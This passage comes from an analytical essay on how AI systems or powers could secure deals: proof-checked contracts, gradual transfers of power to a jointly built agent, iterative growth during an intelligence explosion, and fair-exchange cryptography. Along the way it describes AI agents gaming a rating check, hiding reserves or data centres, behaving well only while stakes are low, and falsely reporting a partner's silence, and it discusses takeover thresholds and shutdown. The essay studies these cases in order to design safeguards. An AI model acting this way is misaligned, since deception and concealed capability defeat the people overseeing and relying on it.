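A mismatch can result from a stray bit flip as well as from cheating, and a cheater can use this as an excuse, so the parties need an agreed way of investigating mismatches. The design also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to prevent anyone from bypassing the devices. Cankaya assumes the system is already in place and leaves its secure installation for later work, so the parties would still need something like Dai's secure joint construction at the start. The system also can't reveal a second data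 centre that B doesn't know about.

A joint agent could perhaps use the same principle. A and B would each build a machine to run the agreed program, and the agent would act only when both machines gave the same instruction. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. But either side could stop the agent by changing its own machine's output, so they would have to agree in advance what would happen to the assets in that case. Otherwise one side could wait until it had received its share of the benefit and then block the rest.

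### Contracts that require a proof before each action

The techniques above mostly concern which program a machine runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) focuses on keeping an agent's actions within a deal, without anyone having to inspect the agent. Two parties sign a contract in a precise formal language and give its enforcement to a checkpoint called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents the deal concerns. The agent doing the work can affect these only by sending requests to the Airlock, each with a mathematical proof that the action will respect the contract. The Airlock is a joint agent that only has to check proofs and carry out the actions they permit.

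In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Total spending may not exceed €2,000, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The parties choose an AI model and prompt to rate the hotels, and they accept its ratings as final. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency.

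The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it. The agent then books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later, it receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock refuses that too. Both requests fail because the contract doesn't allow them, so the Airlock doesn't need to recognise the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as a fraud.

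For each request, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove:

*For every situation consistent with what the agent can see, and every situation that the action could bring about from there, the contract's conditions hold.*

Suppose the agent has spent €900 and wants to book another hotel for at most €1,000, including fees. The total could reach €1,900, so the agent can prove that it will stay within the budget. If the hotel could cost up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, so that statement would be false and no proof of it would exist. The agent also has to prove that the Airlock's description of the action covers this case, because if the description listed no outcomes, "every outcome is acceptable" would be trivially true. The world may change while the agent is working on its proof, so the proof also has to allow for those changes.

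Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, so the untrusted agent does the difficult work. The parties also don't have to write rules against every possible way of breaking the budget. They state the budget, and the agent can follow any plan if it can prove that each step stays within it.

The Airlock pays the agency its €300 only after the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. It then pays without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, it returns the money to the family.

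Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the start of the contract to its end, whatever the agent requests, even if it is malicious. They have written the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, none of them about the agent's intentions, and they correspond closely to the four things that B had to check:

- The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, and the contract's conditions must express the protection that the parties want.
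- The Airlock must run the agreed software, which the parties confirm by remote attestation.
- The Airlock must control what it is supposed to control. For payments, it has to keep the account's credentials to itself, and the payment company must refuse instructions from anyone else.
- The agent must have no other way to affect the outcome, and the descriptions of the available actions must cover everything that could happen during them, including changes made by outsiders.

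So the parties still need the other techniques as well as the mathematics. An attack on the chip that attests the Airlock would undermine the guarantee, and so would a payment company that accepted instructions from someone else. The parties can at least see each assumption and agree on who will be responsible if it fails.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents can find the proofs in time, what resources the system requires, or whether people can write contracts that capture what they mean. They note that a test must count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every request would never break a contract. The theory so far covers only one agent acting under one contract. A deal in which A and B both act on shared resources would need an extension, which they plan to publish separately.

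The guarantee also prevents forbidden actions but doesn't require the agent to do anything, so an agent that sits idle for 30 days breaks no condition. The withheld payment gives the agent a reason to work, but it may not be enough if the agent could gain more by letting the deal fail.

### When the contract is wrong

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair a contract with the wrong terms. In their example, a contract for a family trip requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require them to be for the same place and dates. The agent could then prove that every booking was allowed and collect its payment, even though the family couldn't take the trip.

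Hotel ratings have a similar weakness. A hotel could tailor its description to get a high rating from the AI model, and the Airlock would enforce the result exactly as the parties had agreed.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to translate the parties' wishes into formal conditions, explain the result in plain language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but nobody would want. The family could then see the mismatched flight and hotel before signing. A computer can prove that the contract's conditions guarantee a trip that meets a written definition of success, but the family still has to decide whether that definition describes the trip it wants.

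## Can handing over power in small steps replace trust?

Two AI systems may overlook something when they inspect a joint agent or each other, however careful they are. If they hand over their assets a little at a time, they lose less from an oversight. Small steps can also remove the reason to cheat, because a party that cheats gains from one transfer but loses all the later ones. This works fairly well for goods such as data and computing time, but less well for power, since a party that has gained enough power no longer needs the rest of the deal.

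### How large can a step be?

Suppose A owes B 100 units of computing time and B owes A 100 units of data. Each unit is worth 1 to its giver and b to its receiver, where b is more than 1. At each step, both sides simultaneously hand over a fraction f of what they still owe. If one side holds back, the other stops for good.

Say each side still owes R units. If A keeps to the deal until the end, it gives up R units at a cost of R and receives R units worth bR, so it gains (b − 1)R. If A cheats now, it receives one more instalment, worth bfR, and hands over nothing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

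bfR ≤ (b − 1)R, which means f ≤ (b − 1)/b.

R cancels out, so the limit is the same fraction of what remains at every step. If b is 2, each side can hand over half each time, in steps of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. If b is 1.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

A party that cheats keeps what it would have given up in the current step but loses its net gain from all the later ones. When b is 2, the net gain per unit equals what the party gives up per unit, so a step can be as large as all the later steps combined. When b is 1.1, a step can be only a tenth of their combined size.

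Exchanging all 100 units at once sets f to 1, which exceeds the limit for any b. When b is 2, this exchange is the swap of caps from the prisoner's dilemma, multiplied by 100.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling recommended small steps even for parties who will never deal with each other again. He wrote that they may "create the equivalence of continuity" by dividing one large issue into consecutive parts. In his example, two donors to the Red Cross have no future dealings except the remaining instalments, but those can be enough to sustain the agreement.

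### What caution costs

The limit on f holds only if both sides want what the deal offers. If B would accept a loss to hurt A, or has miscalculated, A loses whatever it hands over in the step when B cheats. With b at 2 and the largest safe steps, that could be 50 units. Steps of 5% of what remains reduce what A risks in the first step to 5 units, but moving 90% of the total takes 45 rounds and moving 99% takes 90, while steps of one half move almost 94% in four rounds.

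Slow handovers also leave more time for something to go wrong. Let p be the chance that each round is followed by another. If A keeps to the deal, it expects to gain (b − 1)fR in this round, and its expected gain in each later round is p(1 − f) times that of the round before. Adding these up and comparing the total with the bfR that A could get by cheating gives a stricter limit:

f ≤ 1 − 1/(bp).

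With b at 1.1 and p at 0.95, the largest safe step falls from 9% to about 4%. If p is 0.9, then bp is 0.99 and no step is safe, however small. With b at 2, the largest safe step shrinks to zero when p falls to 1/2, which was also the threshold for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dividing a deal into steps creates repeated rounds, but A and B still need a good chance of being around for the later ones.

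Steps that are too small can also waste much of a good deal. If b is 2 and p is 0.95, steps of 47% give each side an expected 95 of the 100 units of profit available. Steps of 5% give each side only about 51, because an interruption will probably come before the transfer is complete.

### The last step

A and B never finish if they keep halving what remains. After ten steps, each still owes about a tenth of a unit. If their assets come in whole units, or if they have agreed on a closing date, some step must be the last. A party that cheats at that step has no later steps to lose, so both hold back. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate at the step before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither party transfers anything, however small the steps are.

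*Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2019) illustrates the problem with Charon, who ferries the dead across the river Styx. If a passenger pays in advance, Charon has no reason to finish the crossing. If payment is due on the far bank, the passenger has no reason to pay after arriving, so Charon has no reason to set out.

Their solution assumes that nobody bothers to cheat for a very small gain. This could be because working out how to cheat takes effort, or because the other side has a minor way to retaliate. Embarrassment can also keep people from taking a small advantage. It might not stop two AI systems, but a small bond, forfeited for cheating, would have the same effect.

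A and B can then plan the steps backwards from the end. Suppose b is 2 and neither side will cheat for a gain of 1 or less. The last step can be 1 unit, and each earlier step can be 1 unit larger than all the later steps combined. Working backwards, the steps before the last are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, which leaves 37 for the first step, so the whole exchange takes seven steps. If b is 1.1, it takes 26 steps.

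Martin and Schlag prove that, for a broad class of two-party deals, making each step as large as this rule allows takes the fewest rounds possible. Equal steps take more rounds because they all have to be small enough for the last one to be credible. In one of their examples, a seller and a buyer take turns, and the seller's work becomes less valuable to the buyer as more of it accumulates. When the parties ignore gains below 1% of the total surplus, equal steps take 50 rounds and shrinking steps take 18. Impatience lengthens the schedule. If each party values a payoff one round later at only 90% of the same payoff now, even shrinking steps take 50 rounds.

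The number of rounds usually grows without limit as the gain that the parties will ignore approaches zero. AI systems that would take any advantage, however slight, therefore need a different kind of ending. It helps if the giver loses almost nothing by the last act but the receiver gains a lot from it. Charon can carry the passenger to the dock and collect the whole fee there before letting the passenger off. Martin and Schlag also suggest that someone who sells a bicycle by post could hold back the joint that connects the handlebars until the buyer has paid. B could likewise deliver its data in a jumbled order and finish with the short index that makes it usable.

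A and B could also leave the end uncertain. Martin and Schlag write that Pitchford and Snyder showed in 2004 that this works for a buyer and a seller whose relationship might never end. But they have to divide the good into infinitely many pieces, and the buyer never receives all of it.

### Handing power to a joint agent

So far, A and B have paid each other. The arithmetic changes if they pay a joint agent that will side with whoever complies.

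Suppose A and B start with 50 units of power each, and each gives the joint agent 5 units per round. After k rounds, the agent has 10k and each party has 50 − 5k. If B now stops, the agent joins A, and together they have

10k + (50 − 5k) = 50 + 5k,

while B has 50 − 5k.

| Rounds completed before B stops | A and the joint agent | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 9 | 95 | 5 |

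When B stops, A's next 5 units are on A's side whether or not A has already transferred them. If A and B had been giving power directly to each other, B could have taken A's first 5 units, kept its own and ended up with 55 to A's 45. With the joint agent, A can do no worse than the even balance it started with.

The last step is no longer a problem either, because B is deterred by the power that the joint agent already holds rather than by the prospect of later payments. In the tenth round, B would be defending its last 5 units against 95.

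These results depend on strong assumptions. Power has to be divisible into small pieces, and the joint agent has to see who has handed over their share, because otherwise it can't tell whose side to take. Power also has to keep its full value when transferred, so that 5 units are as useful to A when the agent holds them as when A did. This third assumption may fail if, for example, the agent is slower than A at using what it receives.

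Suppose each unit is only e times as useful in the agent's hands, where e is less than 1. If A makes its next transfer after k complete rounds and B doesn't, A and the agent together have 45 − 5k + e(10k + 5), while B has 50 − 5k. A's side is at least as strong if e is at least 1/(2k + 1). In the first round, e would have to be 1, so A's side is weaker. In the second round 1/3 is enough, and in the third 1/5. The danger is therefore greatest at the start, when the agent is too weak to make up for its inefficiency. A and B can limit that danger by making the first transfer tiny.

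### Does going slowly add anything?

In the 2009 discussion of Dai's post, one participant proposed making the transfer to the joint agent visible and gradual. The critic who had compared the transfer to two people hanging up the phone replied that if the parties can avoid the risk of losing any fraction of their power, they can also transfer everything at once without risk, so going slowly adds nothing. Otherwise, the critic argued, each party still risks losing something to treachery.

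The first half of this is correct. If the joint agent uses each unit as well as A would have, A can hand over all 50 units in one step. If B then hands over nothing, the agent and B have 50 units each, the same balance A and B began with. Dai's fallback clause was meant to guarantee this.

The second half is true but proves less than it seems to, because it ignores the size of the risk. Suppose A and B start with 50 units each, and the agent is 80% as effective as its builders. If A transfers everything at once and B cheats, A and the agent have 40 against B's 50. If they transfer 5 units per round and B cheats at the start, A and the agent have 49 against 50. If B waits until the second round to cheat, they have 52 against 45. A still takes a risk in the first round, but it is a tenth as large as with a single transfer.

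The objection also leaves out incentives. When A and B pay each other directly, doing so in a single exchange gives each side a reason to cheat. Splitting the exchange into suitable steps removes that reason, or at least makes the gain from cheating too small for either side to bother with. A still loses something if B cheats, but B won't cheat if it acts in its own interest.

The critic's argument was stronger for assets that can't be split, because a party has to hand them over in one step no matter how patient it is.

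### Should the steps grow or shrink?

The steps in the model above get smaller to counter temptation near the end of a deal. Much of the research on gradual cooperation instead recommends steps that get larger, which are useful at the beginning, when neither party knows what sort of partner it has.

In papers published in 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson studied partners who don't know how willing the other is to cooperate, and showed that they increase their cooperation gradually. For example, suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will cheat at the first opportunity. With the seven-step schedule above, A risks 37 units in the first step and expects to lose 7.4. If the first step is 2 units, A expects to lose only 0.4.

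The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt (1998) found a similar advantage in simulations of how cooperation evolves. In a strategy they called "raise the stakes", an animal makes a small investment in a new partner and increases it only if the partner matches it. This strategy could spread through a population that didn't cooperate, and cheats could not exploit it effectively. Schelling similarly suggested that negotiators might practise on minor items before they turn to a major issue, so that each side can show it understands the long-term value of good faith.

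A slow start also helps when cheats can easily find new victims. Okuno-Fujiwara (2005) modelled a large society in which strangers meet at random, know nothing about each other's past and can leave a partner at any time. Ending the relationship is a weak punishment there because the cheat can start again with someone else. A stable strategy in the model has to begin with a period of trust-building before any cooperation. A cheat who leaves must repeat that unproductive period with each new partner. Software agents that can easily acquire new identities would create much the same conditions.

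A and B can combine both ideas in one schedule. With b at 2, they could exchange 2, 8, 30, 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, which add up to 100. The small first steps expose a careless cheat before the other agent can lose much. No step exceeds the sum of the later ones by more than 1, so neither agent can gain more than 1 unit by cheating. This schedule takes nine steps, two more than the fastest one.

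Even a well-designed schedule may have to stop early. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) studied two players who can each raise their cooperation but never lower it. Under the best symmetric arrangement, cooperation rises gradually. When payoffs change smoothly, it levels off below the most efficient level, however patient the players are.

The limit on f may explain this. A player can't take back what it has given, so it can only punish a cheat by refusing to give more. In many deals, the benefit of an extra unit falls as units accumulate, and b approaches 1 near the efficient level. If p is 0.99, no step is safe once b drops below about 1.01. The last improvements are still worth having, but the gain is too small to deter cheating. A and B lose little by missing these improvements, since they are the least valuable ones.

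Small steps can also make small-scale cheating easier. Suppose b is 2, the agreed first step is 5 units and B hands over 4.9. The missing tenth of a unit would have been worth 0.2 to A, but A would lose a further profit of 95 by ending the deal. If A's only threat is to end the deal, B can expect A to overlook this shortfall and another in the next round. Schelling points out that someone who faces a large, all-or-nothing threat can often get around it with a series of small encroachments.

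His remedy is to divide the punishment as well. A foreign government may not believe that a donor would cut off all aid over a minor misuse of funds, but it can easily believe that the donor would make a small cut for each small misuse. Likewise, A could hand over only as much power in each round as B did in the round before.

### When a step changes who would win

Computing time and data are useful to whoever has them, but they don't necessarily help B seize the rest of what A owns. Each transfer of weapons, factories or control of a power grid, however, can change what happens if the deal breaks down.

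This doesn't always rule out a gradual deal. Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin (2008) studied a weaker party that makes concessions to a stronger one to avoid war, when neither can make binding commitments. Suppose A could gain 8 by attacking B. If B pays 10 at once, A can take the money and attack anyway. If B instead pays 1 a year, and A values each year's payment at 90% of the one before, the stream is worth 10 to A. Just after each payment, the rest of the stream is still worth 9, so A prefers to wait. Schwarz and Sonin showed that a stream of concessions can keep the peace even if the concessions shift the balance of power, provided that both parties care only about average outcomes. The same arrangement would let a stronger party keep collecting payments by threatening to attack.

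The arrangement fails when a single step can take one side past a tipping point. Suppose A and B each control 50 units of power and exchange some of it as security, much as rulers once exchanged hostages. Anyone who controls 60 of the 100 units can take everything. With b at 2, the earlier limit would allow a first step of up to 25 units, half of what each side has. But if B keeps its own power and takes 10 units of A's, it has 60 and no longer cares about later steps. Every step must therefore be smaller than 10 units, however profitable the exchange is.

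Hidden reserves reduce that margin. If B secretly has another 15 units, it controls 65 out of 115. It needs 69 to reach 60% of the total, so a step of only 4 units is enough. A thinks that any step below 10 is safe and cannot discover its mistake until after B has acted.

A joint agent copes better with a hidden reserve of fixed size. Suppose B has concealed 30 units in the earlier example, where each side hands over 5 per round. If B stops before handing over anything, it has 80 units against 50. After three rounds the two sides are equal at 65, and from then on B is weaker. B would therefore do best to cheat early, which gives A another reason to watch the first rounds closely. But if the reserve is a secret data centre that keeps growing, B may prefer to wait.

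The joint agent has its own tipping points. After two rounds, the agent and A together have 60 units, enough to overpower B if B stops. This makes the agent a strong deterrent, but it also means that B can't safely leave, even if it has found a fault in the agent's program. After six rounds, the agent alone has 60 units and can overpower both its builders together. A gradual handover therefore gives A and B a trial period, but that period ends after the sixth round, well before the transfer is complete.

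Good behaviour during the trial may not tell them much, because even a system that plans to cheat later has reason to be honest while the stakes are low. Leskelä also points out that as competition intensifies, it becomes possible to wipe out other players entirely, so each system expects fewer further dealings. In the model, p falls just as the steps become important. Good behaviour may also reveal little about the joint agent. If its builders have given it the wrong goals by mistake, and it is capable enough to understand its position, it has good reason to behave well for six rounds.

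An indivisible asset creates a similar problem, though its severity depends on when the asset is transferred. Suppose 60 of A's 100 units are a single factory. If A hands over the factory first, it moves 60% of what it owes in one step, which is safe only if b is at least 2.5. If A hands over the other 40 units first, the factory is then everything it still owes, and no value of b makes transferring it safe. So A should transfer the factory early, although B would take the same kind of risk if it had to match such a large first step before knowing whether A was honest.

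If an act can't be divided, Schelling suggests attaching the deal's terms to the visible preparations for it instead. For the factory, A and B could agree that A will admit B's inspectors, then connect B's control system, and finally remove its own system. But A can reverse the earlier steps until it completes the last one, so the sequence makes cheating easier to notice without reducing what is at stake at the end.

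Shutting down is also indivisible in this sense. A system can switch off its copies one by one, but the last copy is either running or not. If the two systems wait to shut down until the joint agent has all their known assets, the agent can switch both off, so neither has to go first. But it can't switch off a copy that nobody knows about.

### Growing in step

Two parties can also move in small steps without transferring anything. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources, though Forethought notes that the parties could also be companies or other groups.

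In the example, each power has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it take nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose both care about the order of magnitude of their final resources, so that 10,000 units have a utility of 4, 100 have 2 and 1 has 0. The gamble has an average utility of 2, so each power would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead, but an even split would give each 5,000.

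Both sides should therefore want the deal now, but either may want to break it later if it becomes confident that it could take everything. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would matter little to a side that had already won.

The proposed remedy is "iterative growth", in which both powers agree to expand in proportion so that neither gets far ahead. If one grows too fast or tries to claim more than its share, the other retaliates. Both have a reason to avoid this because they want the deal to continue. Forethought lists three conditions for this to work. Each power must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both must be patient enough to value future cooperation.

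Whether the second condition holds depends partly on what the parties want. Five thousand units have a utility of about 3.7 on the scale above. A power that breaks the deal and wins with probability q has an expected utility of 4q, so it gains by cheating only if q is above about 92.5%. For a party that values every unit equally, the threshold is about 50%. Forethought's two powers can therefore tolerate a considerable imbalance without either gaining by cheating. The paperclip and staple AIs from earlier might not tolerate any imbalance if each valued every additional part of the universe as much as the last.

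Faster growth makes the first condition harder to meet. Suppose again that anyone with 60% of the total can take everything. If both sides have agreed to grow by 10% a year but one secretly grows by 30%, the cheat reaches 60% in about two and a half years. If the agreed rate is a doubling every year and the cheat quadruples instead, it takes about seven months. Inspections frequent enough for ordinary growth could be far too infrequent during an intelligence explosion, and Forethought warns that a party might find it fairly easy to accumulate the key technologies in secret.

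Arms control offers some precedents. Under the SALT and START nuclear treaties, each side checked the other's weapons by satellite, and later by inspection as well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither could gain much by striking first. Forethought suggests that two powers might similarly preserve a way for each to disable the other's AI capabilities while losing some of its own. Either would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal became worthwhile.

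A time limit might make such a deal easier to sign, but it brings back the problem of the last step. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought observes that if two parties to a deal about power know they will renegotiate it, they may race to be in the stronger position by then, and the original deal may unravel before they do.

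Forethought also considers a joint agent, an impartial military force that both powers build and AI systems control. It thinks the powers could combine such a force with iterative growth, and is more hopeful than not that some mixture of methods would work. Each power could then pay for the force entirely out of its growth, which is an advantage over handing over existing assets.

Suppose each power starts with 10 units, doubles what it has every year, and gives a quarter of the gain to the joint force, which doesn't grow by itself. After one year, each power has 17.5 units and the force has 5. After three years, each power has about 54 and the force has about 29. The force and one complying power then have just over 60% of the total, so together they can overpower a cheat, although the force is still much weaker than either power. Neither power ever has less than it started with. But for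 the first three years, the force can't guarantee victory over a cheat, so the two powers have only the balance between them to rely on.

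## Can an exchange be made fair without a third party?

Since about 1980, cryptographers have studied the same choice for digital goods such as files, signatures and payments, and have proved how much two parties can achieve on their own. Suppose A and B each have a file that the other wants. The exchange is fair if it can only end with both getting what they were promised or neither getting anything. *Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003) also requires that two honest parties be able to complete the exchange, and that an honest party never have to wait forever to learn how it ended. Returning a file can't repair an unfair exchange, because the receiver can keep a copy.

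### Some message has to come last

In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that no fixed sequence of messages between two parties can guarantee a fair exchange. Suppose A and B have a protocol for swapping files that works when both are honest. Neither has the other's file at the start and both do at the end, so however many messages the protocol has, one of them must complete the swap. Say B sends it. B learns nothing by sending it, so B must already have A's file. B can therefore withhold the message and have both files, while A has only its own.

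Faster communication doesn't help either. Even if signals travel at the speed of light, a cheat can wait for the other side's signal before sending its own, as Micali points out in *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties*. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010), in *Impossibility results on fair exchange*, proved that even in a network with reliable timing, fair exchange is impossible unless there is an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance.

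This resembles the problem of the last step in a gradual handover, but here B's motives don't matter. The proof rules out any guarantee against a party that might do anything, but it doesn't rule out exchanges in which B could cheat and would gain nothing by it, which is the aim of a well-planned handover. The proof also assumes that a party either has a file or doesn't, and that the protocol must never fail. Cryptographers have made progress by relaxing these two assumptions.

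### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Suppose A and B have swapped encrypted files, each locked with a 100-bit key, and now exchange the keys one bit at a time. If B stops when it is one bit ahead, it might have 39 bits left to guess while A has 40. At a billion keys a second, B can try every remaining key in about 9 minutes and A in about 18. According to *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures* (Damgård, 1995), the method's basic appeal is that whoever stops early leaves the other with at most twice as much work.

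B could also send random bits, and A would discover this only at the end. In Damgård's protocol, each party first commits to its whole secret in a form it can open bit by bit, and proves that the secret is, for example, a valid signature on the agreed contract. The bits also have to be about equally useful, because if B could work out A's secret from the first half of them, B would stop halfway.

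The method fails when one side computes much faster than the other. Suppose B can try a million times as many keys per second as A. B can stop the exchange when it has 60 bits left to guess and try all the possibilities in about 19 minutes. A has 61 bits left, which would take it 73 years.

*Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) removes the advantage of owning many machines. In its scheme, a party left waiting can recover the secret by repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so as far as anyone knows, a thousand machines are hardly faster than one. The sender can prove beforehand, with much less work, that the squarings will reveal the right secret. But a single faster processor would still give B an advantage, and A may not know what processors B has.

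Boneh and Naor also proved that such exchanges need many rounds. Each message can reduce a side's remaining work only by a limited factor, or one side would have much less work left than the other. The number of rounds must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the key.

*Partially-Fair Computation from Timed-Release Encryption and Oblivious Transfer* (Couteau, Roscoe and Ryan, 2019) instead presents a protocol that limits the difference between the two parties' chances of having what they want at any moment. The protocol can make this difference arbitrarily small, even if a cheating party has far more computing power than the other. It uses encrypted messages that nobody can open before a minimum time has passed.

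### Tossing a coin by telephone

The paperclip and staple AIs from earlier wanted to toss a coin to decide their joint agent's goal. If they have no device that both trust, they could use a protocol that Manuel Blum proposed in the early 1980s. One AI, A, chooses a bit and sends it in sealed form. The other, B, announces a bit, and then A opens the seal. The result is heads if the bits match and tails if they don't. Neither AI can control the result, but A learns it first. If A wants heads, it can refuse to open the seal whenever the result is tails. If B then tosses a coin of its own, A gets heads with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

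More rounds reduce this advantage but can't eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any r-round protocol, one party can bias the other's result by an amount of order 1/r. The cheat can do this by following the protocol and choosing when to quit, without forging anything or breaking any encryption.

The proof follows each party's default, which is the result it will use if the other side stops sending messages. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they always match. The chance of a match therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 over the 2r messages, an average of 1/(4r) per message.

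If a message from A raises the chance of a match by at least that much, A can check its own default just before sending it and use that to decide when to quit. To push B towards heads, A sends the message and then quits if its default is heads, but quits without sending it if its default is tails. A can push B towards tails by doing the reverse. The biases from these two strategies add up to the rise in the chance of a match, so at least one of them is 1/(8r) or more. The exact bound, which also allows for defaults that are unfair at the start, is 1/(8r + 2).

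For more than twenty years, the best known protocols with r rounds had a bias of order 1/√r, so a hundred times as many rounds reduced it only tenfold. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) closed the gap by hiding the round in which the parties first receive the result. In each round, A and B each learn one bit. Before a secret, randomly chosen round, these bits are independent of each other and unrelated to the result. From that round on, both parties receive the same bit, which is the result. If one side quits, the other uses the last bit it received.

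A cheat gains only by quitting in the secret round itself, because before it the cheat has learned nothing useful and after it quitting is too late. The cheat has at most a 1/r chance of picking that round. Even then, the other side's last bit has an even chance of already being what the cheat wants, so the bias is at most 1/(2r).

| Rounds | Cleve's lower bound, 1/(8r + 2) | The hidden-round protocol, 1/(2r) |
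|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.0125 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

With 10 rounds, a party that wants heads and quits the first time it sees tails gets heads about 55% of the time. A refined version also lets chance decide who learns the result first, which roughly halves the bias when there are many rounds. The parties don't need a trusted dealer to choose the secret round, because they can generate the hidden bits together with standard cryptography. If someone quits during that preparation, nobody has learned anything yet, and the other side tosses its own coin.

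The paperclip and staple AIs might avoid Cleve's bound by agreeing that whoever quits loses the toss. They are known to want different results, so neither would gain by quitting. But the staple AI could falsely report that the paperclip AI had gone silent, and someone would have to decide which was telling the truth.

### Guessing when to cut the line

Dai ran into a similar problem in a 2009 forum discussion of programs that read each other. Suppose A and B each own an honest program, and the two programs have checked each other and now need to confirm that the check succeeded. The owners can't read or change the messages, but either can cut the line. If B cuts it after A's program has received the confirmation but before B's program has, A's program cooperates and B's defects. Requiring another acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because B can block that later message instead.

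Dai proposed that the programs take turns sending a 1 or a 0, largely at random. The number of 1s a program has sent may exceed the number it has received by at most one. A program cooperates if it receives N 1s before a time limit, and otherwise defects. The two counts never differ by more than one, so there is only a short period in which one program has reached N and the other hasn't. An owner who wants to cheat has to cut the connection during that period, and the random 0s make it hard to tell when it comes.

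The chance of guessing correctly approaches zero as N grows, probably falling roughly as 1/√N, because the number of signals needed to collect N 1s typically varies by an amount proportional to √N. Moran and colleagues do better because their secret round is equally likely to be any of the r rounds.

Dai's protocol doesn't contradict Even and Yacobi, because it accepts a small chance of an unfair result. It also assumes that each program is honest and that its owner can interfere only by cutting the line. Dai offered it only as a proof of concept, and thought that a jointly built agent might avoid the problem. A single agent that makes both moves doesn't need to confirm anything with a partner.

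### A third party that waits for a dispute

A third party can make an exchange fair by collecting both items, checking them and passing them on. Micali objects that this makes it a bottleneck, and an expensive one, because it has to handle every exchange. In "optimistic" exchange, the third party acts only if something goes wrong. Micali's version for certified email works as follows, with an electronic post office as the third party:

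1. A encrypts a message so that only the post office can open it, and sends it to B.
2. B signs the encrypted message and returns it as a receipt.
3. A sends B the readable message.
4. If A doesn't, B sends the encrypted message and the signed receipt to the post office, which gives B the readable message and forwards the receipt to A.

If B stops after step 1, it can't read the message and A has no receipt. If B goes straight to the post office, A still gets the receipt. If A stops after step 2, the post office gives B the message. Neither gains by cheating, so the post office should rarely be needed. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, uses the same approach for signatures that represent items of value, such as electronic cheques and airline tickets.

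The approach requires goods that the third party can cancel or supply itself. Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the item it can cancel, such as a card payment, be sent first, and the item it can supply second. If the third party can do neither, it may be able to compensate the victim. Otherwise the victim is left with evidence for a court.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, an optimistic player, who waits before calling the third party, gives the opponent an advantage. In Micali's example, B can keep the encrypted message after step 1 and decide later whether to complete the exchange. In a deal over power, B could use the delay to see whether its own position improved, and complete the deal only if it didn't. Micali's protocol can include a deadline to limit this delay.

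The third party can be one of the agents that trade. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes three agents with an endless supply of items to exchange, who take turns acting as the third party for the other two. An agent that helped one partner cheat the other would put its own future exchanges at risk. This cooperation depends on repeated exchanges, so it wouldn't protect a single decisive deal.

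### Blockchains as third parties

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program they all run on it. The contract can hold assets and release them when agreed conditions are met, which makes it a form of escrow whose outcome no single computer controls.

Suppose A and B want to swap coins on two different blockchains. A picks a secret number and gives B only its hash. A locks its coins so that B can claim them by revealing the number within two days, and B locks its own so that A can claim them by revealing the number within one day. When A claims B's coins, the number becomes public and B can use it to claim A's. If A never claims B's coins, both get their own coins back. *DEXO* (2025) describes such swaps as working without a trusted third party. They are consistent with the impossibility proof because the two ledgers act as a third party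 by holding the coins, publishing the number and enforcing the deadlines.

Designers have begun to apply these tools to AI agents. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes a payment system in which the buyer pays before the service arrives and so bears the risk. *TrustedARI* (2026) connects a similar system to an escrow contract, which locks a deposit large enough to cover the highest expected bill. Neither side can withdraw the deposit alone, and the contract settles the bill afterwards using cryptographic proof of what the buyer used.

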